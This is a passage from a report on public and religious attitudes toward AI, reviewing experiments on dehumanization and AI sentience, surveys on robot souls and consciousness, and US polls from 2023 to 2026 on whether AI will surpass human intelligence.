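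One proposed explanation, which Gray, Yam and colleagues discuss in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, is that people expect machines to be perfect. Many of the Americans in Lee's survey expected this in 1963. People with this expectation would have to revise their opinion of a machine sharply after a single wrong answer, but not their opinion of a human adviser, whom they never expected to be infallible.

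Abandoning a program after one error can lead to more errors. Suppose a program gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and a human expert gets 20 wrong. Anyone who watches the program for long will see it fail, and if they then switch to the expert, they double the number of errors. But a single mistake can be informative when it is of a kind that no competent person would make. If a chatbot solves a hard equation and then miscounts the letters in a word, a user learns something about how it works and is right to wonder where else it might fail.

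It is unclear how far this reaction applies to chatbots. Their users regularly come across invented references and wrong sums, and many keep using them. Mistakes today do not show that machines will never get a task right, any more than the dull machines of Turing's day did. Predicting whether they will requires knowing how quickly the error rate is falling.

### Machines that make people seem less human

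Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people dehumanized others more after encountering a machine that seemed emotionally capable. Dehumanizing here means crediting other people with less of a human mind, for example by agreeing that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". In five preregistered studies, participants watched or read about a machine that either did or did not seem emotionally capable, then answered questions about people or made a choice that affected them. If threatened pride were the main reaction to humanlike machines, the effect should have been the opposite, with people thinking more highly of humans after meeting one.

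| Participants | Emotional machine | Comparison machine | Outcome | Emotional | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 451, robot with ordinary abilities | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Dehumanization (1–7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Same study, robot with superhuman vision | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Dehumanization (1–7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
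| 651 | Therapy program | Survey-analysis program | Dehumanization (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| 280 | AI that understands emotions | AI that often misreads them | Chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one | 65% | 52% |
| 331 | Assistant that adapts its tone | Assistant that summarises calls | Gave their bonus to a fund for call-centre staff | 37% | 50% |

The harsh conditions included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing the workers in tiny capsule rooms. Participants read an article about the treatment of workers in Amazon's warehouses and then chose a gift card. Choosing Amazon suggested that the workers' treatment bothered them less.

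Kim and McGill explain the results by assimilation, in which people judge something as more like a similar thing they have been thinking about. An emotional robot seems similar enough to people to belong in the same mental category, but participants still see less mind in it than in a person, which lowers their view of the whole category. In the gift-card study, participants placed AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). The article about emotionally capable AI raised AI's position from 27 to 41 and lowered the person's from 83 to 78.

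The results for the robot with superhuman vision support this explanation. Half the participants in that study read that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, which makes it plainly unlike a person. In that half the effect reversed, and those who watched the robot dance saw other people as more human than those who watched it do parkour did. The 651-person study also included a third machine, a medical program with great diagnostic skill but no emotional ability. Its intelligence alone did not change how participants saw people. Those who read about it scored 2.92 on dehumanizing others, which did not differ reliably from the comparison group's 2.86.

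This seems to contradict Santoro and Monin, whose participants rated feelings as more essential to being human after reading about AI, but the two teams asked different questions. A person can decide that love is more essential to being human and also come to think that the average stranger has less of it. The machines differed too. An article about an AI revolution may make readers think of something powerful and alien, like the robot with X-ray vision, while a therapy program may make them think of something like a therapist. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the different results.

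The effects in Kim and McGill's studies were modest, mostly a quarter to half a standard deviation, and they followed a few minutes' exposure. Still, they appeared in choices involving real money as well as in opinions.

### Whether bias explains the objections

These experiments are better evidence about the charge of hubris than remarks in newspapers, and their support for it is mixed. Gray, Yam and colleagues distinguish the realistic threats people feel from machines, to their jobs and safety, from the symbolic threats, to their identity and values. Santoro and Monin's theory relies on threats to identity, and their results fit it. But when Kim and McGill allowed for how threatened their participants felt by the robot, the results did not change. Raj and colleagues measured threat to identity in two of their experiments and found that it did not account for the penalty on AI writing.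 The feeling that the writing was inauthentic did account for the penalty.

None of these researchers asked whether machines could become more intelligent than people, or whether thinking requires a soul. Someone who rates a story lower because Claude wrote it may still expect Claude's successors to write better than every novelist. To explain the objections, researchers would have to change how threatened people feel and then ask them to predict what machines will be able to do.

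Even a complete psychological explanation of the objections would not show whether they are true. If a man who hates flying would predict a late plane regardless of the timetable, his prediction deserves little weight, but his dislike is no reason to expect the plane to be on time. Similarly, if somebody would call any machine's poem soulless, the remark is not evidence about the poem either way. An argument such as Lawrence's, about slow human communication, has to be answered on its merits, whatever its author's motives are.

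Bias can also favour machines. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* found that short videos presenting chatbots as companions led viewers to credit them with more mental capacities, although the chatbots' abilities had not changed. In the 1960s, many users of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, felt that it understood them. It matched patterns in what they typed and often just turned their sentences into questions.

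## The 2021 British survey on robot souls

The polling company YouGov surveyed 5,153 UK adults in May and June 2021 for Theos, a religion and society think tank, and the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion. Waite and Spencer report in *Spiritual Silicon* that 5% agreed with the statement "I believe that one day robots will have a soul" and 75% disagreed. The other 20% neither agreed nor disagreed, or didn't know.

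More people expected robots to have rights than souls. In the survey, 17% agreed that "one day we will have to extend human rights to robots" and 56% disagreed, so at least 12% of the sample expected robot rights without agreeing that robots would have souls. People who expect this but dislike the idea could also agree, because the statement says "will have to". Agreement rose to 27% among people under 30. It was 11% among people with no science qualification and 26% among those with a master's degree in science.

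The survey had no question about whether robots without souls could think or match people, so the 75% does not measure how many people hold the soul objection. YouGov has separately reported that most Britons thought robots were already more intelligent than humans or would be in the near future. If both findings apply to the same public, at least a quarter of Britons reject robot souls and think robots are, or soon will be, more intelligent than people.

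### Believers and disbelievers who give the same answer

In the whole sample, 51% strongly disagreed that robots will have souls. The share was higher both among people who definitely believed in life after death (62%) and among those who definitely did not (59%).

They probably had opposite reasons. A firm believer may think that God gives souls only to human beings, while a firm disbeliever may think that souls don't exist. The disbeliever would give the same answer about people, so it doesn't reflect a particular view of robots.

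Waite and Spencer warn that figures like these cannot show why people answered as they did. Their survey did not ask directly whether people believe in souls, so belief in life after death is used as a proxy. The two peaks may also arise because some people pick the strongest option on a questionnaire whatever the subject. Anyone who "definitely" believes or "definitely" disbelieves in an afterlife has already picked a strongest option once. The same doubt applies to the peaks among people who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed that humans are at heart spiritual beings. A question about whether the idea that humans have a soul is compatible with science provides better evidence. People who thought it incompatible were the most likely to reject robot souls strongly, as one would expect if disbelief in souls were behind many of the answers. But those who thought it compatible were strongly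 against robot souls too.

Being religious made little difference. Of people who pray frequently, 80% disagreed that robots will have souls, compared with 74% of those who never pray. Similar shares agreed (6% and 5%), so the main difference was that people who pray frequently were less often undecided.

The oddest result is that 12% of people who consider the Bible the actual word of God, to be taken word for word, agreed that robots will one day have souls, compared with only 5% of those who think it is inspired but not literal. Among people who take the Qur'an literally, 11% agreed. Waite and Spencer suggest that literalists may believe God can give a soul to anyone or anything he wishes, which was Turing's reply to the theological objection. The Religion Media Centre's *Yes, the machines are starting to think for themselves* suggests that these respondents may have imagined robots becoming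 more like thinking humans, but that does not explain why literalists in particular would do so.

The gap between 12% and 5% may not reflect a real difference in belief. The survey included only 169 biblical literalists, so 12% is about 20 people and 5% would have been eight or nine. The gap therefore comes from about a dozen respondents. A few people who clicked "agree" on everything without reading would have been counted both as literalists and as believers in robot souls.

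### Belief in souls and intuitive dualism

The share of people who say they believe in a human soul depends heavily on the question. Waite and Spencer cite a 2009 BBC survey in which 70% of people in Britain said they believed in one. In a 2016 YouGov survey, 23% definitely believed in "an everlasting soul" and 37% definitely did not. Belief is more uniform in the United States, where the Pew Research Center's 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study of nearly 37,000 adults found that 86% believe people have a soul or spirit in addition to their physical body. A US poll on robot souls would therefore include far fewer people who say no because they think nothing has a soul.

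Some psychologists think this belief comes easily to people whatever their religion. Paul Bloom argued in *Descartes' Baby* (2004) that children naturally think of minds and bodies as separate things, a tendency known as intuitive dualism. In an experiment published the same year, Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund showed children a puppet play in which an alligator eats a mouse. Many of the children said that the dead mouse no longer needed food but still loved its mother. In 2021 Clark Barrett and colleagues asked similar questions in six populations, including some outside the West. They too found that people were more likely to say that thoughts and wishes continue after death than that bodily functions do, but most participants said in most of their answers that both stop. Dualism may be a way of thinking that people adopt easily rather than the one they start with.

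Intuitive dualism does not explain the soul objection very well. If a mind is separate from its body, it should not matter much whether the body is made of flesh or metal. Films in which a person's mind moves into a computer rely on audiences finding this easy to imagine. A dualist who concludes that a robot cannot have a soul needs a further belief about which bodies souls can join, and that belief most likely comes from religious teaching.

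### What religious authorities say about machines

In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note setting out the Catholic Church's position on artificial and human intelligence. It describes AI as producing new work with a "speed and skill that often rivals or surpasses what humans can do", and accepts that AI can surpass people in fields such as medical diagnosis. It mentions superintelligence without ruling it out. But it holds that AI's advanced features provide "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think."

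The note can hold both views because it means something different by thinking. It criticises Turing's test for considering only whether a machine's responses are appropriate, regardless of what produces them. Human intelligence, on its account, belongs to the whole person and includes reasoning step by step, grasping truth directly, loving, choosing, and learning from an illness or a sunset. The note holds that spirit and matter in a human being form "a single nature", whereas an intuitive dualist would treat the soul as a separate thing housed in the body. It also holds that people normally come to know things through their bodies. On this view, a machine lacks both a soul and a living body with a history.

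Most of this concerns what a machine is, and no test result would contradict it, but a few sentences go further. The note says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" and that its confinement to a "logical-mathematical framework" imposes inherent limitations. The word "currently" leaves the first claim open to revision. The second sounds permanent, but the note does not name a task that the framework makes impossible. It comes closest when it adds that human intelligence is capable of surprising insights. If that means machines will never come up with a surprising idea, AlphaGo's move 37 counts against it, but no proof could count against it if it means that a machine never experiences an insight.

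Pope Leo XIV took the same position in his first encyclical, a letter on Church teaching. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, a papal letter on the condition of workers. The Global Sisters Report calls it the most authoritative document of his papacy so far. In passages quoted by BizNewsAsia's *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence*, Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" but also that they "often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity." He denies that they are like persons, saying they lack experience, a body, joy and pain.

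Some other traditions are more open to the idea that manufactured objects can have spirits. In Japan, where Shinto holds that natural things such as rocks and trees have spirits, some temples and shrines hold an annual service of thanks for broken sewing needles. From 2015, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, near Tokyo, held funerals for hundreds of Aibo robot dogs that Sony no longer repaired, and one of its priests said that everything has a bit of soul. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots have buddha-nature, the potential to become enlightened. Researchers call the belief that machines can have spirits or souls techno-animism. Attending a robot dog's funeral does not prove that its owner holds this belief.

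These practices do not deny that machines can have abilities or a kind of spirit. They also separate the soul from intelligence more completely than the Vatican does, because they include memorial services for needles, which can do nothing by themselves. Someone who thinks this way could not predict what a machine will do from whether it has a soul.

### Whether people think AI is sentient

Surveys more often ask about sentience, the capacity to feel, than about souls. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run a survey on the subject since 2021. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a wave in 2025, but the latest results the institute has published come from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report the answers of 1,099 American adults chosen to match the census:

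| Question | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | 35% | 25% | 40% |

Only a quarter of these Americans ruled out a sentient machine, while three-quarters of the British sample rejected robot souls. The surveys differ in country, year and wording, but the gap is so large that the word "soul" probably accounts for much of it. Many people who reject robot souls seem unwilling to rule out that a machine could feel.

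The institute also put its questions to 1,510 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Only 11% of them believed that sentient AI already existed. They were less religious than the census-matched sample, and more of them had talked with an AI (64% compared with 29%). Pauketat and colleagues adjusted for characteristics like these but could not explain the different attitudes. This is a reason for caution about other studies that recruit through Prolific.

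In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked both groups how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by various dates. By subjective experience they meant consciousness, including both perceptions and feelings. The median member of the public gave 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. The median researcher gave 1%, 25% and 70%. Only 6% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation emails did not mention the topic, so they are unlikely to have joined because of an interest in consciousness.

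These answers suggest that believing in souls does not stop people from thinking machines could be conscious. If 86% of Americans believe in a soul, at most 14% do not. Half of Dreksler's public sample put the chance of a conscious AI by 2100 at 60% or more. If both figures held for the whole country, at least 36% of Americans would both believe in souls and think conscious AI more likely than not this century. Prolific's participants are less religious than the public, so the true share may be lower, but it is unlikely to be small.

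### Tasks that people think require experience

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI could reach human-level performance at various tasks without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI therapist, judge or author of complex books would need it. The researchers reached no such majority for any of the tasks.

This survey answer expresses the linking premise, which is far more common than newspaper remarks about souls would suggest. The premise also limits people's forecasts. Suppose a woman is certain that no machine can judge cases as well as a human judge unless it has experiences, and gives a 30% chance that a machine will have experiences by 2034. To be consistent, she can give at most a 30% chance that a machine will judge cases that well by then. If she thinks conscious AI is impossible, her limit is zero. The public's median estimate for 2100 is 60%, though,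 so the premise pushes back the forecast for a machine judge without ruling one out.

The premise may not be true. The researchers know more about how AI systems reach their results, but that does not make them experts on consciousness, and the survey did not ask either group for reasons. Although the question was about performance, some of the public may have been thinking about what a judge ought to be. A defendant might reasonably object to being sentenced by something that has never been afraid, even if its sentences were as fair as anyone's.

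Evidence can settle the question about books. In an earlier experiment, readers preferred a chatbot's short poems to those of famous poets when they did not know who had written them. A complex book is harder to write, but publishers could test one in the same way, by hiding the author's name.

### The experiments with Corion

People often don't distinguish feeling from independence when they think about machines. To separate the two, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues described a fictional AI assistant called Corion to 2,702 Americans, also recruited through Prolific, in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025). Corion did the same jobs in every version, such as calculating, solving problems and summarising information.

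The first experiment varied only autonomy, the capacity to direct oneself. Some participants read that Corion had switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and had stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. Others read that it could not switch itself on. The second experiment varied only sentience. In one version Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and in the other it felt nothing. The table shows approximately how much average ratings rose when Corion had each quality.

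| Rating | Rise when Corion was autonomous | Rise when Corion was sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy (0–100) | 63 | 37 |
| Corion's sentience (0–100) | 30 | 63 |
| Corion's mind, covering both feeling and thinking (0–100) | 28 | 45 |
| AI in general is harmful (1–7) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI in general deserves decent treatment (1–7) | 0.6 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Participants who were told only that Corion had feelings assumed that it also ran its own affairs, and those told only that it ran its own affairs assumed that it had some feelings.

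The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, told every participant whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, using all four combinations. This removed most of the guessing. Autonomy made people consider AI more harmful, but sentience no longer did. Sentience may have increased fear in the earlier experiments because people imagined that a machine with feelings would also follow its own plans. Moral concern was higher when Corion had either quality or both than when it had neither.

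These effects on fear and moral concern were small, and people were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary machine. The larger effect on Corion's mind score is partly a result of the survey's design, because some of the questions behind that score were about whether Corion had feelings, and participants had just read that it did. Since participants were randomly assigned, the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the overall levels of their answers, which come from a Prolific survey. Corion had the same jobs in every group, so participants changed their view of how people should treat AI without learning of any new task it could do.

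### Moral status, worth and responsibility

A machine's moral status, meaning whether anyone can wrong it, depends a great deal on whether it is conscious. Switching off a machine that feels nothing harms nobody, unless a person wanted it running. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* that 71% of Americans in earlier waves of the Sentience Institute's survey thought sentient AIs deserve respect. Among Dreksler and colleagues' respondents, the median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that a machine had experiences before giving it some moral consideration, and the median researcher wanted to be 65% confident.

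Both groups, however, gave little support to civil and political rights, such as voting, for AI systems with experiences. Support for protecting the welfare of such systems was much lower than support for protecting animals, and closer to support for protecting businesses. In the Sentience Institute's 2024 survey, 66% of the census-matched sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

AI companies disagree about this too. Dreksler and colleagues note that at least one leading company, Anthropic, had begun to assess whether its models might have welfare, while Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". The two companies could make the same forecasts about AI's abilities and still disagree about whether anyone has obligations to it.

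The public and the Vatican disagree about who can be responsible for what an AI does. A strong majority of both of Dreksler's groups agreed that an AI system with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that only a human being can be a moral agent, so the people who decide to use AI must answer for the results. On the Vatican's view, a person must take responsibility when a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour, even if the program misses fewer tumours than any doctor.

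The Vatican treats human worth in the same way. *Antiqua et Nova* explicitly grounds a person's dignity in being created in the image of God, not in skills or achievements. An unconscious patient has as much dignity as a mathematician. *Antiqua et Nova* also warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything would threaten people who base their worth on being the cleverest beings on Earth. A Catholic who accepts the Vatican's view has no need of the superiority objection, because such a machine would not affect human dignity.

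## Polls on whether AI is or will be smarter than people, 2023 to 2026

In recent YouGov polls, about a quarter of Americans called it unlikely that AI will ever become more intelligent than people. But in an October 2025 YouGov poll, 61% called it likely that AI will never become more intelligent than people. Whether the superiority objection appears to be a minority or majority view therefore depends on which result a reader sees.

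### The same question in 2023, 2025 and 2026

YouGov asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 whether AI would eventually become more intelligent than people (*How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will*, 2023). It asked 1,132 adult citizens the same question in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and another 1,099 between 31 March and 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

| Answer | April 2023 (probable order) | March 2025 | April 2026 |
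|---|---|---|---|
| It already is | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 30% | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 15% | 17% | 19% |

The matching of figures to answers in the 2023 column is partly inferred. YouGov's six figures were, in order, 27, 30, 14, 9, 6 and 15, and they make most sense if the first is for "very likely" and the fifth is for "it already is". If they followed the order YouGov used in 2025, 27% of Americans would have thought in April 2023 that AI was already more intelligent than people, twice the share two years later, when the models were much better. Only 15%, rather than 23%, would have thought AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people.

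The share who thought AI was or would be more intelligent than people fell from 63% in 2023 (or 71% in the less likely order) to 60% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026. The share who called it unlikely rose from 24% to 27% between the two later polls, but each has a margin of error of about four points, so that rise could be due to chance. The share who answered "not likely at all" rose from 9% to 14%, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce.

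AI improved a great deal over these three years, so progress alone did not persuade more people. But all three polls were taken before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and people who had used chatbots mainly for emails and recipes had seen little of what the best systems could do.

In April 2026, 19% of respondents were unsure whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Of the rest, a third thought it unlikely.

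In the April 2026 poll, 7% of respondents said that some AI systems were already conscious, 33% thought that some definitely or probably would be, 33% thought that this definitely or probably would not happen, and 27% were unsure. Since 54% thought AI was or would be more intelligent than people and only 40% thought it was or would be conscious, at least 14% believed in its superior intelligence, present or future, without believing that it was or would be conscious.

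### How 61% could say "never"

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future", with no "not sure" option. For each prediction, the last column of the table gives the smallest possible share of respondents who called both it and the first prediction likely.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Also expected "never surpass" |
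|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | at least 25% |
| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer | 15% | 45% | 60% | at least 21% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | at least 24% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | at least 14% |

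The minimum for the prediction about control works as follows. 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control, which leaves 37% who thought it unlikely. Even if all of that 37% were among the 61% who said AI would never surpass human intelligence, the other 24% would have to come from people who also expected to lose control of it:

$$61 + 63 - 100 = 24$$

The true overlap could be as high as 61%. If the two answers were independent, it would be about 38% (0.61 × 0.63).

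Some of these pairs of views are compatible. A machine that can do any intellectual task a human can has equalled people, not surpassed them. The prediction about control is harder to reconcile with the first one, because it describes AI as "so intellectually advanced" that people cannot control it. Still, a person might imagine losing control of machines that are each about as clever as a human but run continuously in millions of copies.

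Others may fear AI for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Jerry Hildenbrand, the columnist who denies that machinery is intelligent, wrote in Android Central that he would have answered this poll mostly as the majority did. He worries about scammers and people with an agenda who use AI to sway public opinion, but he does not expect killer robots. A reader can easily see only one side of the poll's result. Hildenbrand's column says the poll shows that most Americans think AI "will surpass the ability of normal folks", but the first figure it lists is the 61% who said AI will never surpass human intelligence.

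People who are unsure can also reasonably call two opposite outcomes "somewhat likely", such as a wet day and a dry day when the forecast gives an even chance of rain. Only 22% thought it very likely that AI would never surpass people, and 25% thought it very likely that people would lose control. These figures total 47%, so it is possible that nobody answered "very likely" to both.

Another possible cause is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. They may be in a hurry, want to be polite, or have no opinion and find it easier to think of reasons for a claim than against it. In this poll, a majority called each of the five predictions likely, including the hopeful one about cancer and the one about the destruction of humanity. We would expect this result if many people leaned towards agreement, but it does not prove that they did.

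If 24% of the sample would have called anything likely, taking them out of both totals leaves 37% who thought AI would never surpass people and 39% who thought it would become too advanced to control. Those two groups add up to the remaining 76% of the sample, so all of the remaining respondents could have answered consistently. Among them, 49% would have said "never" (37 out of 76). Agreement bias could therefore explain the apparent contradiction, but even this much of it would leave far more objectors than YouGov's other question found.

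Part of the remaining gap exists because the Yahoo poll had no "not sure" option, so people had to choose a side. When YouGov offered that option, 15% to 19% chose it. But even if everyone who was unsure in April 2026 had sided with the objectors, the total would have been only 46%.

The two questions are also worded in opposite directions. YouGov's repeated question is whether AI will overtake people, so someone inclined to agree will call that likely. The Yahoo statement is worded the other way, so the same person counts as an objector. It also combines two claims, and some respondents may have been answering the claim that "AI will continue to improve", which almost anyone would accept.

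Putting each version of the question to a random half of the same sample would show how much the wording matters. The Yahoo poll did this with a question about the demolition of the East Wing of the White House, showing half the sample a quotation from President Trump praising the project. The quotation hardly changed the answers, with 26% approving in both halves. The poll did not include a reversed version of its statement about AI.

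Without such a test, the share of objectors can only be estimated roughly. If people are equally inclined to agree with either wording, the true share among those with an opinion is about 47%, halfway between the 33% in the April 2026 poll and the 61% in the Yahoo poll. The two polls differ much less on firm opinions. In April 2026, 14% said it was "not likely at all" that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 22% of the Yahoo sample said it was "very likely" that it never would. So perhaps one American in six firmly holds the superiority objection, and many more lean towards it when a pollster puts it to them.

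Most Britons told YouGov that robots were, or soon would be, more intelligent than humans, so British objectors also seem to be a minority. There are probably fewer objectors than people who rejected both answers, since some of those people may only have thought it would take longer.

### AI compared with the average person

In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 American citizens, 33% said that AI can think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. In April, 10% had said that AI was already more intelligent than people. Opinion probably did not change that fast. "The average person" is a lower standard than "people", which can mean everyone, including the cleverest. The April question was also about the future, and "it already is" was one of six answers.

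The July poll asked about kinds of reasoning and about particular people as well:

| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |
| The average person | 33% | 29% |
| The average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Donald Trump | 52% | 19% |
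| Joe Biden | 51% | 17% |
| Barack Obama | 37% | 27% |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, astrophysicist | 23% | 27% |

Creativity was the only kind of reasoning on which more people favoured humans than AI, consistent with Lovelace's remark that machines originate nothing. Similarly, in the April poll, 38% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to create original ideas and 52% trusted it little or not at all, while 47% trusted it to provide accurate information.

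When Americans compared AI with people, their answers partly reflected their opinions of those people. They rated AI's thinking above the average high school student's by a margin of 27 points, but above the average person's by only 4 and the average professor's by only 1. The margins over Democrats and Republicans were 13 and 15 points, much larger than the margin over the average person. YouGov attributes this to supporters of each party having a low opinion of the other side's intelligence.

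One YouGov result counts against the charge of hubris. When people were asked to compare their own thinking with AI's, more rated AI's as better than as worse. Of the 14 individuals on the list, including the respondent, only Tyson came out ahead of AI. Americans may overrate humans in general, but on average they do not seem to believe that they themselves think better than AI.

They are more willing to think they are better than other people. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 54% were confident that they could tell AI-made content online from content made by people, but only 21% were confident that others could. In the same poll, 56% admitted that they had at least once mistaken something made by AI for something real.

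For all three kinds of reasoning, Americans who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to say that it was better than humans. This may be because using AI teaches people what it can do, or because people who think highly of AI use it more.

### More capable, but less welcome

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly survey with Bentley University, compares opinions of AI with those in 2023. Americans still thought AI did worse than people on every task Gallup had asked about in both years, but fewer thought so than before. The share who said AI was worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now consider AI about as good as people, not better. The share who said AI was better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to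 29%.

This is compatible with the fall, on YouGov's repeated question, in the belief that AI will become smarter than people, because people can see that a machine is catching up and still doubt that it will overtake them. What most users see gives that doubt some support. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice looks as good as a doctor, but a patient can't easily tell whether it is better.

Gallup also found that people came to like AI less as they came to think it was more capable. The share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase in any age group. Over the same year, the share of all adults who expected AI to reduce American jobs over the next decade rose from 73% to 79%.

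### Who the objectors are

The table shows the share of each age group who thought AI was not very likely, or not at all likely, to become more intelligent than people. It also shows the share who thought it likely that AI would "never surpass" people in the Yahoo/YouGov poll.

| Age | Unlikely to become more intelligent, March 2025 | The same, April 2026 | "Never surpass" likely, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
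| 18–29 | 26% | 32% | 65% |
| 30–44 | 22% | 28% | 57% |
| 45–64 | 22% | 22% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 22% | 29% | 65% |

Young adults are about as likely to object as older adults, and may be slightly more likely, even though they use AI far more. In March 2025, 21% of those under 30 used AI tools every day, compared with 3% of those aged 65 and over. Each age group in the polls on objections had only a few hundred members, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance.

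This doesn't fit well with the idea that familiarity by itself makes people drop the objection. The under-30s who doubt AI may be the ones who don't use it, or frequent users may have seen it make up enough references that they no longer expect much of it. The growing hostility to AI that Gallup found among the young may also contribute, since people who dislike a technology have a motive to think little of its prospects. Choosing between these explanations would require individual respondents' answers, because averages don't show which young people objected.

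The overall share of objectors varies even less by party than by age. In March 2025, 26% of Democrats, 23% of independents and 22% of Republicans thought it unlikely that AI would become more intelligent than people. In October, 64% of both Democrats and Republicans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, but 29% of Republicans called it very likely, compared with 19% of Democrats. Yet YouGov found in July 2026 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect it to be good for society.

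In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of both men and women gave the same answer. They differed more in how often they were unsure. In March 2025, 21% of women and 12% of men were not sure whether AI would become more intelligent than people, while almost equal shares called it unlikely.

YouGov chooses its samples from people who have signed up to answer surveys online, then weights the answers to match the population. People who avoid the internet cannot take part, and they may be more sceptical about machines than others of the same age and education.

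### Fear of AI among people who doubt its intelligence

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The wording also accounts for part of this high figure. In April 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and only 45% were concerned. A threat to survival is milder than extinction, and it is easier to be concerned about something that could happen than about something that will. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", which 18% did. Timing may have added to the difference, because Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

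YouGov's polls can be compared more fairly over time because their wording stayed the same. Between March 2025 and April 2026, the share of people concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 45%, while the share who thought AI was or would be more intelligent than people fell from 60% to 54%. If people feared AI mainly because they expected it to be smarter than them, the two figures should have moved in the same direction.

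Turing might have expected this result, since he thought people who dread thinking machines tend to convince themselves that such machines are impossible. But the national totals don't show whether the same people became both more afraid and more doubtful. If Turing was right, objectors should be more worried about AI than other people, and YouGov could check this by comparing each respondent's answers to the two questions.

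Quinnipiac's results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people may fear how others will use AI without thinking AI is smart. When Quinnipiac asked what concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

"Dismissal" is therefore a poor description of the public as a whole. To fully dismiss AI, someone would have to think both that it will never surpass people and that it poses no serious danger. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, no more than 37% thought AI would stay under control, so no more than 37% can have thought both that and that it would never surpass people. If Quinnipiac's figures are right, only 25% of Americans have little or no concern about human survival, so no more than that can fully dismiss AI.

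Most objectors also don't seem to think that AI can be left unregulated. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. If objectors are 27% of the public, as in YouGov's April poll, two-thirds of them would not oppose the requirement even if everyone who opposed it were an objector.

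## What Americans expect AI to do in ten years, task by task

Respondents who are asked whether AI will be "more intelligent than people" have to decide for themselves what that means. YouGov has also asked respondents to forecast how capable AI will be in ten years at each of 22 kinds of professional work, compared with the people who do that work for a living.

The ten-year forecasts below come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a poll of 1,145 adult citizens in March 2024, and YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 in spring 2026. The 2026 poll also asked how AI compares with professionals now. Each figure is the share who answered "much better" or "somewhat better than people".

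| Task | In ten years (2024 poll) | In ten years (2026 poll) | Now (2026 poll) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 57% | 45% | 47% |
| Predicting weather patterns | 47% | 40% | 33% |
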